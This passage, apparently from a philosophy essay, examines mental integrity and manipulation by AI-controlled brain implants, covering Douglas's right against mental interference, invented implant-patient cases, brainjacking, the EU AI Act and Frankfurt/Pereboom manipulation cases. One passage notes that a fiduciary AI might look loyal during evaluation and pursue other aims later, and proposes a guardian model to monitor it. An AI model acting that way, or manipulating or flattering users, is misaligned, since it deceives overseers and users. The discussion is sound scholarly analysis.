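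Buller thinks this fear may be misplaced. He argues that the processes most important to mental integrity are conscious ones that belong to the person as a whole, such as deliberating about what to do. But on the most influential account of the extended mind, the processes that can extend into tools are unconscious, such as Otto's storage of an address he isn't currently thinking about. So even if the thesis is true, the threat from neurotechnology may be quite modest.

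This argument usefully corrects the picture of a mind exposed on all sides, but stored information can still affect conscious thought. If someone changes 53rd Street to 35th Street in Otto's notebook, he can deliberate well and still walk to the wrong place. The argument is also less reassuring about electrodes than about notebooks, because a stimulator that makes a woman feel tired changes her conscious state immediately. Buller's distinction also makes strong parity harder to defend. If tampering with a notebook affects only the less important processes, it is hard to see why it should be on a par with tampering with a brain, where conscious processes take place.

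### Is a separate right necessary?

If the route doesn't matter in itself, it is less clear why people need a special right against interference with their minds. In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) argue that such a right is too demanding. They also argue that it is unnecessary, because existing concepts such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and exploitation can explain what is wrong with most violations of mental integrity. If the doctor calmed the resident without her consent so that she would stop complaining, several of these concepts would already apply. They also object that the concept of mental integrity often lumps together the ethics of brain inputs and brain outputs. That is a fair objection to any right that covers both stealing someone's neural data and changing her mood.

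The definitions that Tesink and colleagues collect show why the debate is difficult. Inglese and Lavazza define mental integrity as the ability to form thoughts and carry out plans without direct interference from neurotechnology. The route is part of this definition, so a screen that did the same damage wouldn't count. Birks and Buyx say that one way to interfere with someone's mental integrity is to intentionally create or alter a desire by means other than engaging with their autonomous thought. Levy should prefer this definition, because it doesn't mention the technology. But it would also seem to cover a baker who blows the smell of fresh bread into the street, and Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel complain that such broad definitions find violations everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones.

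They would accept a narrower and more rigorous definition as an alternative to dropping the idea. Aas defends the right but agrees that it is unclear exactly what it would involve, and he uses their objections to work out what its supporters would have to show. The right could be useful even if it covers no new kind of wrong. Philosophers may already have a word for what happens to a woman whose colleague secretly drugs her, but she would still need a law that recognised the harm to her mind. Such a law wouldn't have to treat brain stimulation differently from other methods.

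### When other things are not equal

Levy's original principle applies when other things are equal, and with brain stimulation they often aren't. The resident might become calm before anyone had explained the new setting to her, whereas she could start objecting to the new room while the staff were still packing. Her daughter would notice the new room on her next visit but couldn't see that the stimulator's settings had changed. But a doctor could restore the old settings quickly, while the old room might already have a new occupant.

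Levy can take speed, reversibility and detectability into account, because they affect what happens to her. He denies only that the route matters apart from them. If the staff instead calmed her with a hidden device that played a sound too faint to notice, and the device was as hard to detect and stop as the stimulator, he would have no reason to judge that less harshly.

Two real influences may rarely match so closely. Douglas could match his spray and his green paint only by stipulating that they matched, and Heinrichs calls ethical parity "at best a rare exception". Someone could therefore accept Levy's principle and still want much stricter rules for an AI that controls a stimulator than for one that writes on a screen. Those rules would also have to cover any screen that was as fast, as hidden and as hard to escape as the stimulator.

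## The third position: the line is sensitivity to reasons

Thomas Douglas, who invented the green corridor, draws the line according to the kind of process that changed the person's mind. He doesn't draw it at the senses, and unlike Levy he doesn't look only at the effect. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), he argues that people have a right against interference with their minds. This right covers some actions that alter a person's mental states through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's description of the book, the change must also be significant.

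Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, gives the example of someone who comes to believe, correctly, that it will soon rain. A friend might tell her the forecast or point at the dark clouds, or somebody might electrically stimulate whatever circuits underlie the belief. Her belief is true in both cases, so its truth doesn't distinguish them. But if the sky had been clear and the forecast dry, an honest friend would not have led her to expect rain, while the electrode still would have.

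The clearest breaches of the right are nonconsensual neurointerventions, which change someone's mental states by physically changing her brain. Douglas thinks subliminal images and loot boxes can breach it too. Loot boxes, which are virtual boxes of random prizes in some computer games, work by conditioning, so a player can feel a strong urge to open another one whether or not it is worth the money.

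Someone can waive the right, even in advance, as when a patient agrees while well that doctors may sedate her if she becomes delirious. A strong enough opposing reason can also outweigh the right. Douglas keeps it separate from any right against manipulation, because on some accounts manipulation requires giving someone a false, irrational or otherwise faulty state of mind. On those accounts, a neuroscientist who secretly gave people true beliefs wouldn't be manipulating them, but he would still be interfering with their minds.

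### Lucien's gloom

Douglas's first argument for the right uses a series of cases about Lucien, the man with gloomy dreams in the example Cassinadri borrowed. In the original case, Lucien has been feeling low and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through his brain. His mood improves for a week and nothing else changes. Douglas thinks the housemate has wronged him and asks which right could explain why.

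Lucien had no chance to refuse, but that can't be the full explanation. A stranger who compliments his outfit also changes his state of mind without asking first, and wrongs nobody. So the right to refuse must depend on some other right. Douglas tries several candidates, changing the story each time so that the candidate no longer explains the wrong:

- **Control over his own mind.** Suppose a brain tumour holds Lucien's gloom at a level he can't change. He then has no control over it for the housemate to reduce.
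- **Independence from other people.** Suppose a barista has been causing the gloom by spiking his coffee. Other people were already determining his mood, so the housemate doesn't make it any less independent.
- **Autonomous or rational thought.** Suppose the drug makes him gloomy only in dreams about drifting clouds, which have no story or words and which he never remembers. The housemate brightens the dreams without touching any of his reasoning.
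- **His body.** Suppose the current changes his brain just as much but has no mental effect. Douglas still objects, but finds this less serious than brightening the dreams, or at least a different sort of wrong.

He concludes that a right against interference with the mind itself best explains the wrong that remains. Douglas and Forsberg give a more everyday example. One barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in a sad customer's coffee, and another puts asthma medicine in a wheezy customer's. The two drugs interfere with the body to a similar degree, yet giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a further way.

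The barista example is probably more persuasive than the dream example. Once Douglas has ruled out every other explanation, all the housemate has done is make a forgotten dream slightly less sad, and Douglas himself says the wrong may be mild. Someone who thinks Lucien's only real complaint is about the electrodes on his scalp won't be persuaded by the rest.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish where the right ends. In 2024 Douglas claimed only that changing a mental state by purely physical means is enough for interference. He then described a housemate who plays a buzzing sound that the sleeping Lucien associates with good news. The sound brightens Lucien's dream through a mental process, and this looks like interference too. But if every influence that bypasses reasoning counted, so would wearing perfume on a date. Douglas left the problem for later work, and his answer in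 the book is the criterion of insensitivity to reasons.

### Owning a mind

The other argument starts from self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves roughly as they own their property. Douglas argues that if a person owns herself, she owns her mind, and so has a right against interference with it. Douglas and Forsberg had earlier sketched this step for a legal right, without committing to it. Some people defend the right over the body by saying that the body is the self, part of it, or closely connected to it. They should accept at least as strong a right over the mind, since most leading accounts of the self give the mind the larger role.

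Only people who already believe in self-ownership will find this persuasive. It also leaves open what counts as trespass, as appeals to ownership usually do. A homeowner can object if a stranger walks into her kitchen, but not if a neighbour's new fence makes her want to replace her own. Similarly, a good argument can change a mind far more than a small electric current can, yet no one considers the argument a trespass. Sensitivity to reasons is supposed to explain the difference between the two.

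### The shelf and the spray

Douglas had already found that reasons are hard to use as a dividing line. Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* starts with nudges, which steer people's choices by arranging their surroundings to trigger quick mental shortcuts. Critics complain that nudges don't treat people as rational, either because they work through irrational processes or because they make people's decision-making less rational.

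Suppose a prison cafeteria puts its healthiest food at eye level, where people are more likely to choose it. The staff explain the policy, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt would defend the placement with an "ecological" account of rationality, on which a way of deciding is rational if it reliably helps a person achieve her ends in the kind of environment she is in. Even a quick, unconscious habit can be rational in this sense. Most prisoners presumably want to stay healthy, so on this account the placement makes them more rational, because their habit of taking what they notice now serves them better.

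Next, suppose the cafeteria is cool and the prisoners drink too little. The staff visibly spray the air with a hormone that the body produces when dehydrated, and explain why. Some prisoners feel thirsty and take a cup of water. On Schmidt's account, responding to thirst is rational because thirst usually leads people to drink when they need to, and the spray makes thirst serve the prisoners better. His defence of the shelf therefore also covers the spray, yet it is hard to believe that staff who drug the air are treating prisoners as rational.

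Schmidt could point out that the hormone works partly through chemistry, which is neither rational nor irrational. But a staff member who recommends the spinach because it contains vitamins also relies on vibrations in the prisoner's eardrum. It would be better to say that the remark about vitamins gives the prisoner a reason and the spray doesn't, but the shelf doesn't obviously give him one either.

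Levy's defence of nudges would fill this gap. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy (2019) argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to them. When an option is prominent, people tend to take it as recommended, and following a recommendation is often sensible. Two years earlier, in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he had in mind cases in which presenting evidence in the right way moves even people who want to believe a false claim towards what the evidence supports.

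Douglas doubts that people recognise the arrangement of a shelf as a recommendation. To recognise a recommendation, a person has to be sensitive to whether anyone is making one. Someone who treated every receipt on the pavement as a tip to visit the shop would sometimes be right, but only by luck. Douglas cites a food placement experiment by Kroese and colleagues, in which only 3 of 91 people who had been nudged could identify the nudge afterwards. The nudge worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. People seemed to be responding to where the food was, regardless of why somebody had put it there.

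Levy could make a weaker claim, that a nudge communicates "you have a reason to eat this" and that people recognise the reason if their response is sensitive enough to whether they have it. Perhaps the shelf works better on people whose blood sugar gives them special reason to eat healthily. But Douglas can then stipulate that the hormone spray works much better on prisoners who are more dehydrated. Their response would then depend on how much reason they have to drink, so by Levy's weaker claim the spray gives reasons too.

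Opponents of neurointerventions can respond by looking for a mistake in the reasoning of Schmidt, Levy or Douglas, or by finding another way in which the spray fails to treat people as rational. Defenders of nudges can look for a difference between the shelf and the spray, or accept that some nonconsensual drugs treat people as rational.

Grant Rozeboom's objection to Schmidt gives the opponents their most promising reply. He agrees that nudges can make people more rational, but denies that this amounts to treating them as rational, since the nudger may still fail to recognise a person's authority over her own decisions. A man who hides his wife's cigarettes may help her do what she really wants, but he hasn't left the decision to her. This explains what is wrong with the spray, but it also counts against the shelf, which is a problem for anyone who likes nudges.

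The thirst drug is also a problem for Douglas's later criterion. If its effect closely tracks dehydration, the process looks sensitive to reasons, so the right against mental interference may not cover it. Douglas could still object that the drug interferes with the prisoners' bodies. He could also say that it tracks too few reasons, since a prisoner who had to fast before an operation would feel just as thirsty despite having a very good reason not to drink.

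### Replacing one influence with another

Defenders of nudges sometimes make a simpler argument. Some food has to be at eye level, so staff who put the salad there only replace one influence with another of the same kind, and that wrongs nobody. Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, applies this argument to a university cafeteria that sprays a drug that causes a mild desire for vegetable flavours. Customers' brain chemistry was already affecting their appetites, so the spray also replaces one influence with another.

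Nudges are also usually deliberate and usually push customers towards different food, so neither objection distinguishes the spray from them. The best reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies. But Douglas notes that the right over the body normally rests on deeper rights, such as personal autonomy, which critics think nudges violate as well. A defender of nudges must therefore accept the spray, give up some nudges, explain the difference, or insist on it without an explanation.

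Giving up the defence, at least in this general form, seems best. Everybody's mood depends on brain chemistry, so the defence would excuse nearly any secret use of a mood stimulator.

### Six cases

Suppose a woman has agreed to have an implant but hasn't agreed to any of the following influences. The middle column gives a rough test of whether each process is sensitive to reasons.

| Influence | Would the result differ if the reasons did? | Interference on Douglas's criterion? |
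|---|---|---|
| An AI argues that she should rest, citing mistakes in her work | Yes, if she checks the argument | No |
| A chatbot's flattery makes her trust it | Only partly, since undeserved praise may work just as well | Unclear |
| A subliminal image makes her keener on a brand of tea | No, even if the tea is bad | Yes in kind, but perhaps too slight |
| An evoked touch truthfully reports contact | Yes, because without contact she would feel nothing | No |
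| The same touch occurs when nothing is there | No | Yes in kind, but one touch is probably trivial |
| Stimulation lifts her mood | No, it would lift on a terrible day too | Yes, if the change is significant |

Flattery is hard to place because people reject obviously false praise but also enjoy praise they should doubt. How far people weigh what a chatbot tells them is an empirical question, so even the first row depends on her checking the argument.

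The two touches are both direct under Bublitz's definition, but Douglas's criterion distinguishes between them. It also groups the subliminal image with the stimulated mood.

The truthful touch is much like reading a gauge. Suppose a robotic hand has a pressure sensor, and the implant stimulates her brain whenever the sensor detects contact. She feels a touch and can decide what to make of it, just as she can see the needle move on a boiler's pressure gauge and decide whether to believe it. Either instrument will mislead her if it is stuck. So if the line is sensitivity to reasons, some writing to the brain falls on the same side as reading a gauge.

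But the sensitivity in this example comes from the sensor, which isn't part of her reasoning. An AI could check facts with great care and then use stimulation to put only true beliefs into her brain. Her beliefs might track the evidence better than if she had read it herself, and most people would still be appalled. The criterion seems to allow this if the process includes the whole chain from fact to brain. But if it includes only what happens inside her head, it is no longer obvious why the truthful touch meets the criterion.

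The most plausible answer is that the touch gives her evidence, while the implanted belief gives her a conclusion. She can still ask whether the sensor producing the touch is working, as she can with the gauge. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* offers an account closer to this, on which people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons. An implanted belief would plainly violate that right. A touch might not, because it isn't a belief or a desire, although a false one could still deceive her.

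### How sensitive is sensitive enough?

The phrase "sufficiently sensitive" in Douglas's argument about nudges needs a threshold, and nobody has supplied one. A touch sensor that is right 99 times in 100 is surely good enough and one that fires at random surely isn't, but the criterion doesn't set a cutoff between them. Ordinary persuasion wouldn't meet a very strict standard, because people often respond to a speaker's confidence as well as her evidence. Douglas also asked in 2024 whether a person must explicitly recognise a reason or whether her response need only track it.

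Moods raise a further difficulty, because it isn't clear what counts as a reason for one. Sadness seems more fitting after a death than after a good lunch, but many moods aren't about anything in particular. A stimulator that cheered a woman up only when she received good news would track something relevant, but she would have no more chance to judge its effect than if it had cheered her up at random.

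The right also needs a minimum size of change. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* points out that without one, the right would cover even changes caused by the news. The criteria that Cassinadri took from Douglas include how central the altered mental states are. Douglas (2026), in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, explains that a state can be important because many others depend on it, like a belief that the scientific method is reliable, or because the person values it, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago.

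He isn't sure whether knock-on effects also count towards the size of an interference. In his example, someone slips a mood-boosting drug into a gloomy person's coffee, and partly as a result the person develops a passion for model trains. The same question would arise with a stimulator that made a woman very slightly more cheerful each time she opened a particular app. Each change in her mood might be too small to matter, even if after a year she was spending every evening on the app.

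## The fourth position: what matters is whether the user can see, resist and withdraw

The fourth position starts from practical concerns and judges an influence by how much control the person keeps over it. A woman whose stimulator makes her slightly more cheerful whenever she opens an app would probably want to know about it and be able to stop it, though she may not care whether philosophers count it as interference.

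In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas borrow three tests from the debate on nudges. People should be able to see an influence, it shouldn't make them less rational, and they should be able to resist it. They add a fourth test, consent kinetics, which concerns how a device can affect its user's later decisions to give or withdraw consent. TRICK stands for transparency, rationality, irresistibility and consent kinetics. By autonomy, they mean the capacity to make decisions in line with one's own values, beliefs and preferences, and to carry them out. All the patients in the paper are invented, so the cases can't show how often real implants help or harm, but they do help to test whether more control over a device always means more control over one's life.

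### Four people with the same implant

NeuroGuard is an imaginary implant for epilepsy. It detects signs of an approaching seizure and sends pulses to prevent it, and its AI gradually learns each patient's warning signs.

Maria, a journalist, used to have a seizure every week. With a brain implant, she has one or two a year. An app notifies her of each intervention and lets her veto it. She is also less anxious, so she judges her situation more realistically. Kiener and Douglas conclude that the implant has made her more autonomous, which seems right. But these improvements happen together, so we can't tell from her case how much the veto adds to her autonomy. Most of the gain may come from having fewer seizures.

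Maya, a scientist, finds knowing that a seizure is coming almost as disabling as having one. After long discussions with her doctors, she switches on a "Stealth Mode", in which her implant works without telling her. She can no longer see or veto individual interventions, yet she is better able to run her life. Kiener and Douglas separate type transparency, which means knowing that the device is there and what it generally does, from token transparency, which means being told of each intervention. Maya keeps the first and gives up the second. They think type transparency should come first, because a patient needs it to refuse or end the treatment. In their view, doctors should add token transparency only when it helps that patient.

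They also allow "delayed disclosure", in which doctors temporarily hold back some details of how the device works to avoid overwhelming the patient. This is riskier than Maya's arrangement because she chose what not to know, whereas a patient can't agree to wait for information unless she is told it exists.

Daniel controls his implant's settings. He finds one that makes him profoundly calm, then chooses stronger and more frequent stimulation until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. Kiener and Douglas treat this as a problem of transparency, but the harm seems to come from his ability to order more stimulation, not from being told about each pulse. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) explains that patients with DBS can usually change their settings only within limits that a clinician has fixed. By restricting what he could choose,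 such limits would probably give Daniel more control over his life.

Alex, a student, uses the version of NeuroGuard most like the imaginary assistant that tells a tired user to take a break. When a long study session puts him at risk of a seizure, the device stimulates parts of his brain associated with relaxation and fatigue, and he feels an urge to rest that he finds hard to resist. Kiener and Douglas argue that this can still increase his autonomy, provided he wants to avoid seizures and a gentler prompt wouldn't have worked. They compare the device to a guardrail.

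Kiener and Douglas also argue that two standard complaints about manipulation don't apply to Alex. Robert Noggle objects that manipulators make things seem more important than they are, but rest really is important to Alex at that moment. Luc Bovens objects that manipulation separates what moves people from what would justify their actions, but Alex gets tired just when he has good reason to stop. They conclude that low resistibility is only an "imperfect proxy" for a loss of autonomy, although they acknowledge that an AI now partly controls what Alex does.

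Their argument depends on the device pursuing Alex's own goal and recognising the danger correctly. He can't check either from the feeling of tiredness, because he would feel just as tired if the algorithm had made a mistake or the manufacturer had its own reason for wanting him to go to bed. Being able to resist would protect him in those cases, even if it makes him worse off when everything works. He could perhaps give up a veto over each pulse if he could review a log the next morning and change the rules, for instance by forbidding the device to tire him during an exam. Maya's choice makes sense for the same reason, since she kept control over the arrangement when she gave up control over the individual pulses.

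### When the device affects judgement

Robert, who has bipolar disorder, has a different imaginary implant, EmoTune, which evens out his moods. He gets an offer of a stressful job far from his family and his therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about it, the chip calms him. He takes the job, and his health suffers. An off switch would hardly have helped him, because the chip had removed the unease that might have made him use it.

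Taylor uses the same chip to suppress painful emotions after a trauma. This also cuts him off from some of what his choices mean to him, but he does it for a limited time and on professional advice, so that he can take part in therapy. Kiener and Douglas think a temporary loss of rationality can be worth it for greater autonomy later.

Robert's story is the harder case for the fourth position, because noticing, resisting and withdrawing from an influence all require judgement, and some devices act on judgement itself. Good controls therefore protect the user of a mood stimulator less than the user of a device that only stops a tremor.

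### When someone else takes control

Pugh and colleagues discuss what they call brainjacking, in which someone takes control of a patient's implant without authorisation. When they wrote, they knew of no case involving DBS. They argue that brainjacking need not always reduce the patient's autonomy, although it seems obvious that it would. They distinguish decisional autonomy, making decisions in light of one's own desires and plans, from practical autonomy, being able to carry them out.

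In the simplest case Pugh and colleagues describe, a malicious stranger interferes with the stimulation that lets a man with Parkinson's disease move properly. He can still decide what to do but can't do it, so he loses practical autonomy. They point out that tampering with a pacemaker could have much the same effect, so this loss has little to do with brains in particular.

Betty has severe anorexia. She agreed to DBS, and it seemed to help her eat, but now she wants to stop because she sees anorexia as part of who she is. Her parents wonder about taking over the device. If the illness has distorted her values, stimulation might make her more competent to decide, and she might then endorse her desire to eat. That endorsement would make the desire her own on some theories of autonomy, though on others she could still object to how she acquired it.

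This is why Pugh and colleagues think unauthorised control could sometimes increase autonomy, or at least one part of it. But they also insist that giving people new abilities they have validly refused doesn't respect their autonomy, so it doesn't follow that Betty's parents may go ahead. That depends on whether her refusal is valid, and frightened parents are not the best people to decide that alone.

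Carl uses DBS for Parkinson's disease, but only at home because it makes him hypersexual. Someone switches it on while he is running errands in town, and he sexually harasses a person there. Afterwards he feels no different from before, and he begins to doubt whether he can ever be responsible for what he does. Pugh and colleagues connect his situation with the idea of freedom from domination in republican political thought. People lack this freedom whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does, so a slave lacks it even under a kind master who never gives an order.

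The idea of domination gives the fourth position a good answer to Alex's case. He may be better off for every nudge towards bed, but if the manufacturer could rewrite his implant's software overnight without asking him, he would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. The same is true of many apps, though an app can't make him tired directly. Pugh and colleagues end by asking whether replacing a patient's judgement with an algorithm, with the patient's consent, is always more respectful than a well-meaning person taking over without consent. Answering yes means relying heavily on the patient's consent.

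### Consent from someone the device has changed

Victor, the last of Kiener and Douglas's patients, is a pianist with bipolar disorder. His EmoTune implant steadies his moods but unexpectedly dulls his passion for music. In one version, the implant then makes his fingers clumsy. Other treatments would save his playing, but he no longer cares about it, so he consents to keep the implant. In another version, he stops taking a drug for his hand tremor because the tremor no longer bothers him. He understands the consequences, passes the tests of mental capacity and is under no outside pressure, but the implant has helped to produce both decisions.

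Kiener and Douglas think it would be reckless for his doctors to accept either decision without further discussion. They suggest several conversations over time, or weakening or pausing EmoTune while he decides. They acknowledge that the doctors may not be able to force treatment on him in the end.

Their advice would let a doctor question nearly any refusal, since the device might have caused it, and repeated conversations can become a way to avoid accepting the refusal. Victor wouldn't be neutral with the chip paused either, because bipolar disorder also affects people's decisions.

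Morente Parra's worry about consent applies to Victor and leads to the general objection that consent given once can't cover a device that changes the person who gave it. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, grants that a patient can reasonably decide before surgery that relief is worth some change in his personality. But the patient may be unable to assess afterwards how he has changed, though relatives and friends can help. Lavazza thinks an adaptive device would be even harder for its user to endorse.

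Defenders of such consent can reply that people can commit themselves in advance. Pugh and colleagues discuss a patient first described by Leentjens and colleagues. Stimulation relieved his severe movement problems but made him manic, and the mania didn't respond to treatment. While he was competent, his doctors asked him to choose between stimulation in a psychiatric ward and being bedridden for life. He chose stimulation. Pugh and colleagues compare him to Ulysses at the mast. The patient gave up his competence to make many later decisions so that he could live the kind of life he most wanted.

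The reply works for this patient because stimulation had already made him manic, so he knew what he was agreeing to. Victor had no such warning, and no doctor could list in advance everything that a learning algorithm might do over ten years. For cases like his, Kiener and Douglas suggest meta-consent, in which the patient agrees before treatment how doctors should handle his later consent. Victor could have asked his doctors to turn the chip down once a year and ask for his consent again, or to talk to his sister if he ever stopped playing.

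Meta-consent is the better reply for most implants, because the patient only has to plan for being changed and doesn't need to know how. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an implant may stay in for decades, whereas Ulysses needed his crew to ignore him only for an afternoon. It is not clear why a man who no longer likes the piano should be bound by a decision he made twenty years earlier, when he still liked it.

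### What the rules cover

Existing and proposed rules deal with both reading and writing, but they are generally more specific about reading. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation by any route. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

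- Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system picked up in training, even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines are non-binding.

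The Act's Recital 29, an explanatory passage, mentions machine-brain interfaces and also covers influences that people notice but can't resist. That would fit Alex's fatigue if the device used it against his interests. But the recital exempts lawful medical treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent, and most brain stimulation today is medical.

The wording also suits screens better than electrodes. The recital covers "stimuli" that an interface presents to people, such as sounds, images and video, and the guidelines add touches too faint to notice. A current that lifts someone's mood isn't quite a stimulus in this sense, though the broader phrase "manipulative techniques" probably covers it. The guidelines' example of the danger of brain interfaces is a gaming headset that secretly gets a player's brain to reveal her bank details, which is mainly a danger of reading from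 the brain. The ban also wouldn't help a woman whose mood someone lifted for an afternoon without asking her, unless she then did something seriously harmful.

In *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, Elizalde Carranza examines four of the Act's bans that might apply to neurotechnology. Three concern predicting crimes, recognising emotions at work or in education, and classifying people by sensitive characteristics, and these restrict what a system may infer about a person. Only the fourth, the ban on manipulation, restricts how a system may change someone.

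UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. The Recommendation covers devices that influence the brain, including DBS, as well as those that measure it, according to a brochure from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. It calls on governments to provide safeguards for neural data, such as explicit opt-in before anyone collects or shares it, except in life-threatening emergencies. Its guidance on influence is vaguer. Governments should prevent manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's reward system, and should "address" the questions that nudging and closed-loop environments raise.

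Other provisions cover reading and writing equally. At work, people must actively opt in to any use of neurotechnology and can opt out at any time. UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz, who also called for transparency and redress, told UN News (2025), "Humans have to be in the loop." Taken literally, that would rule out Maya's Stealth Mode, so it is better understood as a demand that a person should answer for what the device does.

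Lavazza's proposal is more even-handed. He defines mental integrity so that reading, spreading or altering a person's mental states without consent violates it, and he wants implants to detect, signal and stop all three. This would help Carl more than Alex, whose device already has permission to act on his brain.

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) deal with controllers who have permission. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a lawyer, whom the law requires to put a client's interests first because the client can't easily check the work. They argue that people are in an even weaker position with AI that interprets brain signals and acts on them, since it may use signals people aren't aware of and act within milliseconds. So they propose building three fiduciary duties into such systems: loyalty to the user over profit, care in testing and monitoring, and confidentiality.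 A second AI, the "guardian model", would check each proposed action and block any that broke these duties.

They acknowledge that a model might learn to look loyal during evaluation and pursue other aims later. They also accept that it is hard to define a user's best interest without restricting her freedom. In Betty's case, a device loyal to her health would keep stimulating, while one loyal to her wishes would stop. As a compromise, they suggest letting users overrule the AI.

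Fiduciary duties would suit stimulation well, because someone who can't judge each pulse has to trust whoever controls it. But the clause that Bhattacharjee and colleagues drafted for privacy law applies to businesses "collecting or processing Neural Data". An adaptive stimulator would fall under it, because it has to record brain activity to adjust itself. A stimulator that relied on data from a phone instead might not record any. A company could use such a device to cheer a woman up every time she opened its app, without owing her a duty of loyalty under this clause.

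## Does it matter who caused a desire if the person endorses it? The neurosurgeon cases

A woman whose stimulator cheers her up whenever she opens an app may come to love the app and be glad that she loves it. It is then hard to say what she has lost. Philosophers of free will have argued about a similar puzzle for more than fifty years, usually by imagining a neurosurgeon who causes the desire. They wanted to know whether people can be morally responsible in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think they can, and incompatibilists think they can't.

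### Black, who never has to act

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that a person can be responsible for what he did even if he could not have done something else. He began with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something when another person threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to move him, but he acts on his earlier decision, so he seems fully responsible. Critics could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty.

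To block this reply, Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to make a certain decision but would rather not reveal himself. Black waits, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide differently, he will step in and make him decide as Black wants. Jones makes that decision for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Frankfurt proposed a weaker principle, under which a person is excused if he acted *only* because he couldn't have done otherwise.

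Black has to know in advance what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before one of the two choices, which would give Black a sign to go by. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common objection, the "flicker of freedom" response. If Black relies on a sign, Jones could have shown a different one, so he did have an alternative. But Jones doesn't control the twitch, so it is a very weak basis for holding him responsible.

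Frankfurt left Black's method open. It could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. A machine programmed to do the same job could also replace Black, much like a standby device that stimulates the brain only when it detects a certain signal. The method makes no difference because Black never uses it. The story therefore supports a conclusion only about influence that is available but not exercised. Jones may still have a complaint, because he lives under Black's domination even though he is responsible for everything he does.

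### Wanting to want something

If a person's responsibility doesn't depend on having alternatives, it must depend on something else. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt argued that it depends on the relation between her desires and her attitudes to them. An addict has a first-order desire for the drug. If he also wants that desire not to move him, he is an unwilling addict, and he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. On Frankfurt's view, as Pomona College's notes on the paper summarise it, people have free will when they are free to will what they want to will. A willing addict wants his craving to move him and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would try to get it back if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

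Frankfurt's account fits some cases of stimulation well. A patient who feels a stimulated urge and wishes it would go away resembles the unwilling addict. But anyone skilled enough to implant a desire could presumably implant approval of it too. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) describes the standard objection that manipulated people who seem unfree can meet all of Frankfurt's conditions for freedom.

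Frankfurt accepted this consequence. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing in 2002 that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". His only other condition was that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. That condition would rule out a crude implant that left someone with one strange craving. But it also means that the more skilfully a surgeon adjusts a victim's other attitudes to match, the more responsible the victim becomes, which is hard to accept.

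### Four versions of Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, used four manipulation cases to argue against every account of this kind. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons in a deterministic universe. Pereboom gives the full wording of the case with the button in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, and De Marco and Cyr outline the others in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*.

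1. **The button.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill. Without the button he would not have done so.
2. **The design.** Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will later reason in this way, and they then leave him alone.
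3. **The upbringing.** Nobody touches Plum's brain. He grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him.
4. **The ordinary world.** Plum acquires the same tendencies through ordinary deterministic causes, without any manipulators.

Pereboom takes care that Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions even in the button case. Plum is often selfish anyway, so the decision is in character. He approves of the desire he acts on, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. The argument then runs:

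1. Plum is not responsible in the button case.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects whether he is responsible.
3. So he is not responsible in the ordinary world.
4. What is true of him there is true of everyone in a deterministic universe, so compatibilism is false.

Pereboom presents his four-case argument as an argument to the best explanation. He claims that Plum lacks responsibility in all four cases because factors beyond his control determined each decision. The responsibility at issue is the kind that makes someone deserve blame simply for knowingly doing wrong. Pereboom concedes that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions is not being irrational. In Patrick Todd's version, incompatibilists need only the weaker claim that manipulation makes the victim less blameworthy.

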